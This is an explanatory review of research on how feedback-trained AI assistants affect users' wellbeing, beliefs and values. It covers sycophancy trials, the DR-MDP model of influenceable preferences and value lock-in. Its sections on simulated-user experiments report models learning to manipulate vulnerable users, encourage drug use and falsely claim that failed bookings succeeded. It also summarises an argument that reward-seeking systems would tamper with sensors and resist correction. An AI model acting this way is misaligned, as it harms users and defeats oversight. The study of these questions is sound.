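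Discussing a problem left people feeling slightly worse immediately afterwards than discussing a hobby did, by 0.09 on the study's combined wellbeing score. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (−0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04). In each group, between 6% and 8% of people moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or got noticeably worse, and the rates were similar whatever they had discussed.

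This trial also shows that asking users later whether they are better off gives a company better evidence only if it also has a comparison group. Among people who had discussed a problem, wellbeing improved by 0.11 more in those who followed the advice than in those who did not, but the same comparison in the hobbies group gave 0.17. A company that surveyed only the first group would naturally conclude that its advice worked. The differences may instead arise because people who follow advice are more motivated to change their lives, or more inclined to give researchers good news.

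The trial could not show whether talking to a chatbot is better than talking to nobody, because both groups talked to one. It also covered only one conversation per participant, and the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Their automatic filter and later checks suggested that fewer than 1% of participants would have seen such a reply without the filter. Giving GPT‑4o personal details about the user raised the rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and wellbeing at follow-up was 0.05 higher than with impersonal advice. But personalised advice did no better than chatting about hobbies.

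Some trials have found benefits. In *AI companions reduce loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a session with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person and better than watching videos, and that the relief recurred over a week of use. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial, at several institutions, of an AI tool designed to support students' wellbeing. Compared with the control group, students who had the tool became less lonely and felt a stronger sense of belonging, though the standardised effects were very small (−0.03 and 0.04). Resilience also rose over time among students who had the tool, while it stayed steady in the control group.

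These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. De Freitas and colleagues compared a short session with an AI companion to watching videos, while Zhao and colleagues compared a fortnight with a general assistant to a fortnight without one. A chatbot could make someone less lonely on a given evening and still reduce how many people they see over a month. Product design probably matters too, since the students' tool was designed to support wellbeing and ChatGPT mostly helps with tasks. All of these trials lasted only days or weeks, so they can't show whether years of use change a person.

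### What people rate highly

Long-run evidence would matter less for training if users tended to give higher immediate ratings to responses with better long-run effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this for advice about quarrels in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first showed that flattery is common. Across 11 AI models, responses endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

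They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read either a sycophantic reply or a critical one. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got sycophantic replies in the third experiment rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got critical ones, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes, where people rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right and were 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship. Neither making the reply sound less human nor telling people it came from an AI system made a significant difference.

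Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In a preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. Training on those ratings would favour the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments measured what people intended to do straight after reading or chatting, not whether they apologised a week later. In the live conversations, nobody could know who had been at fault. Some people blame themselves too much, and a reply that made them feel more in the right might have helped them. The evidence of harm is therefore clearest for the imagined disputes, where the community had already judged the person wrong.

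In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in real conversations with Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. An automated classifier rated 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversation could lead a user to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement to the AI system, or act against their own values. In one recurring pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users across 50 to 100 exchanges, specifying the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type, which concerned false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

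The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average for all three types of risk.

The pattern changed when a transcript contained signs that harm had happened. Conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief still got more thumbs up than average, but the share was well below average when the user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then telling it "it wasn't me". Ratings fell only when users recognised the harm. People should therefore be asked again later, when they have had more time to notice, but their answers shouldn't be relied on, because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may still believe in it a year later.

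Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a different reply, so the ratings do not prove that people prefer risky replies. Someone in distress may rate a conversation highly because Claude was kind, whatever else it did. Some people also have good reasons to defer to an adviser, as the researchers acknowledge.

Anthropic's training seems to correct for part of this. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the best using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. So the reward model did not reproduce the bias in users' raw ratings, but it did not discourage disempowering replies either. It had little information about what happened to people after the conversation.

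### Predicting a slow outcome from early ones

A company that retrains its model every month cannot wait a year for each result. Economists have the same problem with job-training schemes, whose effects on a career take years to appear. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early outcomes to predict the long-term one.

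The method uses two sets of data. An older set contains both the early measures, *S*, and the long-run outcome, *Y*, for the same people. Analysts use it to work out the index

*I*(*S*) = the average value of *Y* among people with early measures *S*.

The newer set comes from a randomised trial that has only the early measures so far. The estimated long-run effect is the treated group's average index minus the control group's.

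Suppose the company wants to know how a new version of the assistant will affect loneliness after a year, on a scale from 0 to 10. It has two measures after one month: *H*, the hours a week a user spends with friends, and *A*, the number of times a week the user asks another person for help. In data from earlier years, the best prediction of loneliness a year later was

5 − 0.2*H* − 0.1*A*.

In the trial, users who keep the old version average 6 hours and 8 requests, so their predicted loneliness is 5 − 1.2 − 0.8 = 3.0. Users of the new version average 5.5 hours and 6 requests, so theirs is 5 − 1.1 − 0.6 = 3.3. After one month, the company can therefore estimate that the new version will raise loneliness by 0.3 points after a year.

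The estimate is right only if the new version affects later loneliness entirely through the early measures. Formally, this surrogacy assumption requires *Y* to be independent of which version a person used, once *S* is known. Suppose the new version also makes users less patient with their friends, which adds 0.4 points to loneliness over the year without changing anyone's hours or requests in the first month. The true effect is then 0.7, and the index misses more than half of it. The method also assumes that the link between early and late outcomes is the same in the old data and the new trial. That link could change if most people's friends had started using AI as well.

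Athey and colleagues tested their index on a job-training experiment in California. Using employment over the first year and a half, they could predict the training's effect on average employment over nine years. It helped that the early and late outcomes were so similar, since someone who has a job after 18 months is more likely to have one later. It is much less clear which early measures would predict the state of a person's friendships years later.

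The trials above suggest that the obvious early indicators could mislead. An index based on mood during the conversation would have favoured relationship-seeking AI, which had no discernible effect on emotional health after a month. It would also have counted against discussing personal problems, although the associated dip in wellbeing disappeared too. In the deactivation trial, the changes in competence and autonomy were significant at four weeks but not at two. Contact with other people looks more promising, because it changed within days and may account for part of the change in loneliness.

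The index becomes much less reliable once the company trains on it. Suppose the assistant learns to add "why not ask a friend too?" to its answers, and users respond by sending a friend a quick text before they come back. Requests rise from 8 a week to 14, while hours with friends stay at 6. The index falls by 0.6 points to 5 − 1.2 − 1.4 = 2.4, which looks like a large improvement, but actual loneliness may not have changed at all. The old data came from people whose behaviour nobody was trying to change, and those who often asked for help were less lonely partly because they had close friends to ask. Sending a text because the assistant suggested it doesn't create a close friend.

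More early measures would make the index harder to game, but training would still tend to exploit whatever it leaves out. It is safer to keep the index out of the training signal and use it only to decide whether to release a finished version. Choosing among a dozen versions a year gives far fewer chances to exploit the index's gaps than adjusting the model's weights to raise it. The company would also have to keep measuring actual loneliness in a random sample of users every year, and refit the formula when its predictions were wrong.

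### Changing what a feed ranks for

Once a company has evidence that a system's objective is harmful, it can change the objective for some users and measure the effects. Outsiders have done this for social media feeds without the companies' help. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* that they had run on X with 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For ten days the extension moved those posts down the feed for some people and up for others.

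Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by about two points, and seeing more lowered them by a similar amount. The change was small, but it came from ten days of reordering posts that X had already selected. The experiment also adds to the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, which compared two feeds but could not establish whether people's feelings lasted beyond the tweets in front of them. Ten days is still short, and the experiment could not test what would happen if everyone's feed changed and people who post angry messages lost their audience.

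The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, organised by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, extends this approach. It invited teams to design alternative ranking algorithms and used a browser extension to test them on Facebook, X and Reddit over several months. Surveys covered users' wellbeing, political conflict and knowledge of the news. Testing several algorithms against the same ordinary feed and on the same outcomes lets researchers compare objectives directly, which a company's separate internal tests rarely allow.

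The same design could work for an AI assistant. The company could train two versions on different signals, assign users to them at random and keep each user on the same version for a year. Random assignment would show which version caused which effects, but it would leave some users on a version that may turn out to be worse. The company would also have to withhold improvements from part of its market, which would create commercial pressure against running the experiment.

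### Rewarding measured outcomes

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a more ambitious answer in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI systems should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions over long periods, rather than from people's judgements of an action before its effects are known. A health assistant could take its reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor could take its reward from the user's exam results. Silver and Sutton call these rewards "grounded" because they come from events in the world.

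No single measurement captures what a person wants, so one proposal is for the system to learn at two levels. At the lower level, it learns to maximise a combination of measurements. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts that combination. Suppose a fitness assistant at first gives a plan one point for every extra 1,000 steps a day and subtracts one point for every hour of sleep the user gives up. A plan that adds 4,000 steps and takes away an hour of sleep scores 4 − 1 = 3, so the assistant recommends it. The user complains of exhaustion, and the upper level raises the weight on sleep to 5. The same plan now scores 4 − 5 = −1, so the assistant stops recommending it.

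This would fix part of the problem that Denton and colleagues describe. The fitness assistant could not earn its reward by sounding encouraging, because the reward depends on what the user did over days or weeks. Silver and Sutton also see a safety benefit, because a badly chosen reward can be changed in response to signs of human concern or distress before the system has done much damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives some support to that idea, provided the system works slowly enough and lets people change its objective.

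Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the proposal leaves the central technical problem unsolved. He argues that a capable system trained this way would care about its reward and not about the person behind it. If it could raise the measured sleep by tampering with the sensor, it would have a reason to do so. He thinks adding the user's feedback does not help, because the system could get favorable feedback by deceiving or pressuring the user as well as by helping. Such a system would also have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it, and to prevent them from correcting it later. Waiting for signs of distress would then fail, because the system would have learned to keep them from appearing.

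Byrnes is mainly concerned with systems much more capable than a fitness assistant, and his argument depends on how such systems would generalise from their training, which nobody can yet observe directly. A weaker version of his objection does not require a system to plan, and it already applies to current products. GPT‑4o became sycophantic after OpenAI added users' ratings to its reward, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the chatbot that misled them about their quarrels. If the upper level used feedback like this, it would steadily reduce the weight on any measurement that made users uncomfortable.

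This problem is more serious when the user cannot judge the outcome independently of the system. Someone who sleeps badly knows it whatever the assistant tells them, so their complaints are useful corrections. Progress in learning a language can also be judged independently, because an examiner marks it. The two-level design is weakest when the system affects what the user believes or values, because the same conversations then shape both the outcome and the user's judgment of it. Claude users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs judged the outcome more favourably than average.

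## When people's values change, and when the system changes them

What a user wants may change over a year of using an AI assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget the rule and help her order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier rule or her new request, but not both.

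Weighing Alice's two wishes is a little like weighing the wishes of two people, except that the assistant can influence which version of Alice it has to please. Suppose its makers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. It would learn to soothe her, and she would end up content but eating badly.

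Influence here means a change in someone's preferences or beliefs that would not have happened without the system. People go to teachers and therapists partly to be influenced, so influence is not bad in itself. But training can reward a system for influencing people whether or not they would have agreed to it.

### A model in which the judge can change

Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step and never changes. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over a horizon of *H* steps.

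Carroll and colleagues drop that last assumption. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- *S* is the set of states the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. Each cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects the person's judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the system.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′.
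- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that the person, when in cognitive state θ, gives to that step.

A person in one cognitive state can score steps that happen while they are in another. For example, someone sober can have a firm opinion about what a barman should serve them when they are drunk.

The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then stops, he returns to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores each step of being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and each step of being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at 100 and −100 respectively.

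Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment. The first push costs 100, because ordinary Bob judges it, and each later push earns 100. Over *H* steps,

always pushing earns −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200
never pushing earns 10*H*.

Over two steps, pushing Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, pushing him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. The system therefore converts Bob whenever the horizon is longer than two steps, although he objects at the start. The same arithmetic applies to Parfit's drug, which creates a craving and then satisfies it every day.

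A defender of this objective could say that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off converted. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes the scores of Bob's two selves are on a common scale, which philosophers dispute. Ordinary Bob's objection could also be made to grow with the horizon, so that it always outweighed the later gains. But conspiracy-minded Bob could then raise his scores in response, and the escalation would never end.

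The problem gets harder when the same scores and transitions as Bob's describe a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants more, even for the times when she will be tired. Most people would object to what happens to Bob, but many would approve of what happens to Diana. A formula that uses only the numbers has to treat both cases the same way, so it can't match both judgments.

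### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. The third column of the table applies when Bob starts as his ordinary self.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self present at each step | Converted, if the horizon exceeds two steps | Rewards turning people into selves who are easier to please |
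| Final reward | The last self, for every step | Converted, even with a horizon of one | Earlier selves' objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The first self, for every step | Left alone | Can lock in the first self's preferences, or make later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without the system | Left alone | Cannot aim at anything better than the natural course, and can still push people off it |
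| Constrained real-time reward | The self present at each step, but the system may not alter how the person's cognitive state develops | Left alone | Rules out good influence too, and often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present self, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Ignores later harm, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the self chosen | Somebody has to choose, and the system can still push the person away from that self |
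| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

The paper introduces ParetoUD, which chooses a policy in two steps. A policy must first be unambiguously desirable, meaning that no possible self would rather the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that cannot be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Bob's two selves disagree about everything, so only inaction passes. Only inaction passes for Diana too, so her trainer would never speak to her.

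Existing methods resemble some of these objectives, though the match depends on simplifying assumptions. Recommender systems trained on clicks over time are closest to real-time reward, because people click in whatever state of mind the feed has put them in. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has persuaded them of something false, they still believe the false claim when they rate the answer.

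### Why asking again may not help

Under the initial-reward objective, the system can't change the scores it works from, but it can lock a person into the values they started with. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his preferences. The system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest one day, it will try to draw him back, because the earlier Bob would have wanted that. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of someone who endorses unhealthy habits of thought would encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

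The same objective can also push someone away from the values it serves. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves the ambitious Derek urges him to write, and keeps urging him after he comes to hate it. At every step, Derek as he is at that time would score the result at −10.

Learning people's preferences again every month works if they have changed their minds for reasons the system does not control. But if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories each time, and each new round of data will confirm the last. The imagined assistant's monthly ratings have this weakness because they come from people who have just spent a month using it.

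A company could get some outside evidence from users randomly assigned to go without the assistant, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial. This would only roughly approximate the baseline against which Carroll and colleagues measure influence, because those users would still live among people who use an assistant.

### Why changing the horizon is not a cure

Designers could forbid long-range planning, since Bob is safe when the horizon is one or two steps, but this would not prevent influence that raises reward immediately. It would only prevent influence that takes many steps to carry out, or that loses more reward at first than it gains within the horizon. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait gets more reward than honest news on the first day but leaves the reader disillusioned afterwards. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead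 can account for the later harm. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

A long horizon can also cause problems, as Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases. Suppose a person has two possible selves and cannot change back, and that the average reward per step after the change, as judged by the new self, is higher than the best the system could earn without causing it. If the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will cause the change. Any reward lost in changing the person is lost only once, so it matters less as the number of steps grows.

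A system's incentive to influence people does not rise or fall steadily as its planning horizon lengthens. In one small model, influencing the person is impossible within one step, a loss at horizons of two to five steps, the best policy from six to 15, and a loss again from 16 onwards. In another, it is the best policy at every odd horizon but at no even one. That second model is contrived, but a similar problem could plausibly arise in practice. A video service that lengthened its system's horizon to get rid of clickbait could give the system enough time to find ways of making people addicted.

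### What language models learned from simulated users

Bob is imaginary, and the model shows only what a perfect optimiser would do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training produces such strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on conversations that other language models, playing users, had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

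The researchers used four settings. In the first, people discussed problems such as a temptation to take drugs. In the second, people asked for a booking but couldn't see that the tool had failed. In the third, people wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth they asked about politics. Conversations lasted one or two turns.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training when every simulated user rewarded it. The model encouraged drug use and agreed with extreme political views. It left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, which made users more likely to choose them. When a booking failed, it claimed success, asked for more details as if nothing had happened, or suggested the trip might be a bad idea. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

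Few real users would reward harmful replies, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users in the drug and therapy conversations "gameable", meaning that such replies could win their approval. The model learned to encourage those users and to give the rest appropriate advice. It told them apart using background notes that described some people as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. The results held even when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible.

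Some invented numbers show why a company might miss this. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 with everyone, while a harmful one scores 0.9 with vulnerable users and 0.1 with the rest. If the system is honest with everybody, it averages 0.7. If it is harmful only to the vulnerable 2%, it averages

0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.704.

The company would see a tiny improvement. With 10 million users, 200,000 people would be getting harmful replies.

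Williams and colleagues then tried two main remedies. They mixed standard safety data into each round of training, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up to three quarters of the data. They also had GPT-4o-mini, a separate language model, remove harmful conversations before training. For this filtering, they tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a stricter five-point scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned instead to talk people out of booking, which is harder to spot because advice not to travel can be sincere.

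Standard tests mostly missed the damage. Training on gameable feedback often left scores for sycophancy and toxic language unchanged, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data improved the trained model's scores on these tests but did little to improve its behaviour towards vulnerable users. When the researchers had one of the trained models write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but this finding suggests that reviewers should not treat a model's stated concern for users as evidence that it helps them.

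The experiment is stronger evidence that models can learn to exploit people than that they can learn to change them. Most of the simulated users already wanted approval for something harmful, and the model learned to supply it. In the third setting, users who did the harmful thing then had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to show more harm. So the experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit users even in very short conversations, but it does not establish that language models learn slow campaigns like the one against Bob.

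### Later experiments

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the others.

Larger models were safer in the therapy setting, where the rank correlation between size and this gap was −0.84, but more harmful in the other two (+0.81 for advice about harmful choices and +0.72 for politics). Further experiments traced the reversal to features such as whether the system had been given a therapist's role, and whether it was told about the user's character or had to infer it from the user's writing. A bigger model is better at working out what a person wants to hear, so developers cannot assume that a larger version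 will be safer.

Most of the existing safety tests examined did not predict which models would become harmful. Sycophancy scores were the exception. They were most informative in the setting about harmful choices, where models that were less sycophantic beforehand did less harm.

The training method also matters. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst sixteenth of 160 conversations in each round, so one unusual harmful reply could enter the training data if a user liked it. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces what the model already tends to write. They argue that this preserves some of the protection from earlier safety training. In the therapy setting, larger models also earned high scores while encouraging bad habits much less, so high scores did not require harm. This is the most encouraging result in these experiments, although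 a company that can choose from millions of live conversations will find many unusual replies to train on.

Both experiments depend on language models imitating users. *LOGIGEN* (2026) also trained an agent on tasks with a simulated user. When the simulator's replies varied little, the agent learned to exploit the simulator, earning high rewards in training but becoming less robust. Some of what a model learns from simulated users may likewise fail with real ones.

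Evidence from a deployed chatbot supports the simulation results, at least for flattery. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how developers repeatedly improved a chatbot in production. They fitted models to predict when users would give a thumbs up or continue a conversation, but found the predictions unsuitable as a direct training reward. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so a system could earn approval by copying them. Users also tended not to reward clarifying questions, which favoured long answers over checking what the person meant. After an experiment failed, the developers used the predictions only as one of several scores for choosing among finished replies.

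Finding out whether a system changes people requires experiments on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes such experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The researchers separately measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much participants' beliefs and behaviour change. Some of the participants' decisions have real stakes. Measuring the two separately is useful because a model could use manipulative techniques without effect, or could change people's minds without using any recognisable technique.

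### When people change their answers on their own

A company that finds its users' values shifting also has to know how much they would have shifted anyway. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this for one hard moral question in *Moral Change or Noise*. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight characteristics, including the patient's number of children, the years of life a transplant would add, how much the patient used to drink and any record of violent crime.

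The researchers analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. The sessions took place over up to two weeks. Each had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their characteristics shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats.

On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers less often when nearly everything favoured one patient than when the considerations were more evenly split. These changes happened within a fortnight, with no AI system trying to persuade anyone.

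The changes made people harder to predict. The researchers divided participants by how consistently they answered and by how much the pattern behind their answers shifted between sessions. Models fitted to one person at a time had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. For a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. For the least stable people, the individual models also tended to get worse over time, with a clear increase in error for three of the four sessions used for training.

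Some of that error is unavoidable. If someone picks patient A four times out of five, a model that always predicts A will still be wrong one time in five. An error that grows over time suggests real drift, because noise alone would not make last week's answers a worse guide than yesterday's. But drift can have different causes. The most consistent participants came to rely more heavily on whichever characteristic mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they believed, or getting tired and taking a shortcut. An AI system would have reason to follow their later answers in the first case and their earlier ones in the second.

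Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot settle this from people's choices alone and need to ask for their reasons. Their participants were members of the public judging invented patients, not doctors judging real ones.

### What would make a change legitimate

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets and start governing how AI systems affect the way preferences develop. They review evidence that people partly form preferences as they choose. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though both figures give the same information. Even a survey can shape the preference it is meant to measure. On this view, no assistant can avoid influencing people, so its makers have to decide which influence is acceptable.

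The paper proposes that a person's values should develop coherently, in ways the person endorses on reflection, and on the basis of good evidence. The process should also limit manipulation and leave people able to act for themselves in an uncertain future. The paper presents these as aims, which are hard to apply.

The most natural test of a change in values is whether the person endorses it on reflection, but this test is weak when used alone. Conspiracy-minded Bob endorses his new outlook, and the more thoroughly the system has converted him, the more firmly he will endorse it. Asking his earlier self instead would be too strict, because it would reject every change that a person could not appreciate beforehand. For example, a teenager who dreads being made to read novels may be grateful for it at thirty.

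The requirement of good evidence separates Bob from Diana more convincingly. Bob changed because a system fed him falsehoods, and he might change back if he learned the truth. Diana's new attitude to exercise comes from having exercised, and learning how and why her trainer nudged her wouldn't undermine it. A practical test is therefore whether the new preference would survive a full and accurate account of how it came about. The test is not decisive, since a committed conspiracy theorist may dismiss the account as part of the plot. It also doesn't cover changes of taste that involve no false belief, such as coming to prefer a chatbot's company to a friend's.

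Prior consent helps with some of the remaining cases, as it did with the gambler who asked the assistant to help him stop. If Diana hired the trainer to push her, her complaint when she is tired has less force. Schools, public health campaigns and therapists all shape preferences on purpose, and Kanwal and Tran point out that societies accept this as part of these institutions' work. Those institutions mostly state what they are trying to change. But an assistant trained on ratings has no stated aim of changing anyone, so its users have nothing to consent to.

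### Whole societies

The values of a whole society change too, and a system trained on what most people believe today could slow that change. An assistant trained a few centuries ago on common opinion in many countries would have defended slavery. *ProgressGym* (2024) provides a way to study this problem, using nine centuries of historical text and 18 language models that represent past periods. Its three tasks require an alignment method to track values as they change, predict the next change, and manage the feedback when people's values and an AI system's values affect one another. Methods that treat values as fixed cannot attempt these tasks, so the researchers supply two kinds of simple method for comparison. "Lifelong" methods keep learning as values change, and "extrapolative" methods project the changes forwards.

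This lets researchers run experiments on moral change, but historical changes are not labelled as good or bad. A model can learn from old books that opinion moved against slavery, but that shift alone doesn't show that the new opinion was better. A method that only continued trends would also continue a trend toward cruelty. The surviving texts also come mostly from literate people, who were a small minority for much of the period.

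*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests how AI systems might stop change altogether. A model learns people's beliefs from their data and repeats them in an authoritative tone. People become more confident in those beliefs, and the model then learns from that confidence, so the loop keeps counting the same evidence as if it were new.

Their mathematical model has *N* agents, one of them an AI system and the rest people, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Everyone collects honest but noisy evidence at every step. People do not talk to each other, only to the AI. It gives weight λ₁ to each person's reported belief, and each person gives weight λ₂ to its reported belief, where a weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value. When a belief travels from people to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by

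(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is 0.9, a piece of old evidence keeps about half a per cent of its weight after 50 round trips, and new evidence corrects early mistakes. If it is 1.1, the old evidence counts about 117 times as much after 50 round trips as it did at first. New evidence can no longer outweigh it, and everyone becomes certain of whatever the first few noisy observations suggested. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth with probability 1 if the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is greater.

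With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. If the weights stayed the same as the group grew, lock-in would look almost inevitable for a system with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights could change. If the AI gave the whole public together only as much weight as one person, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's belief more than its stated confidence justifies. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than people's opinions, both of which would pull beliefs back towards the truth.

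To test whether the loop could operate in ordinary language, the researchers simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. Each held an opinion on one of four contentious topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model acted as an authority. It summarised everyone's opinions and announced the result, and the simulated people then revised their views. Opinions converged and confidence rose. On one topic, the group began in two camps and held almost the same view after 200 rounds. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but gives little idea of how strongly it would affect real people, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and all of them were copies of one model.

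The evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models. Qiu and colleagues found that the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. They present this as the first real-world evidence of the loop. In some cases diversity rose over time, perhaps because people had found more uses for the models. The sudden drops are suggestive, but messages to a chatbot are a poor measure of what people believe. A new version can also change who uses the product and what for, without changing anyone's beliefs. Even if beliefs did converge, a fall in diversity doesn't show that they were false.

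Some experiments on older recommender systems have found that they create echo chambers and others have not, and reviews of the evidence have reached no firm conclusion. This is a reason for caution about lock-in by AI assistants, which is plausible and has a clear mechanism, but for which the direct evidence is weak. Giving each user a personalised assistant would not remove the risk, because lock-in also occurs in the mathematical model when one person and one AI system trust each other too much.

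### Whether acceptable help is enough

Carroll and colleagues do not think their results make the problem hopeless. People's preferences have always changed, and friends, parents and doctors still help people acceptably without a theory of which of a person's changing preferences to serve. Societies also hold elections although no voting rule is perfect. AI systems might therefore aim for acceptable trade-offs instead of optimal ones.

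This works well for Alice. A friend might remind her of the rule and then order the food if she insisted, or might refuse to help until the next day. People could disagree about which was kinder, but both are decent responses and nobody needs to rank them. It also works for Bob, since hardly anyone would call it acceptable to convert him against his wishes. People can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the DR-MDP formula can't do, because they consider facts it leaves out, such as whether the theories are true.

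The comparison with friends is weaker once training is involved, because a friend does not regularly adjust their whole character according to how pleased Alice was. Training needs a score, and if ordering the food immediately earns slightly more approval than reminding her first, continued training will favour it until the reminders disappear. Either response was acceptable, but a system that never reminds anyone of their own rules is much less so. An assistant that aimed only to be acceptable would need training that gave all good-enough replies the same score. A friend who misjudges Alice also affects only her, and she has other friends, while the assistant would repeat the mistake with everyone like her.

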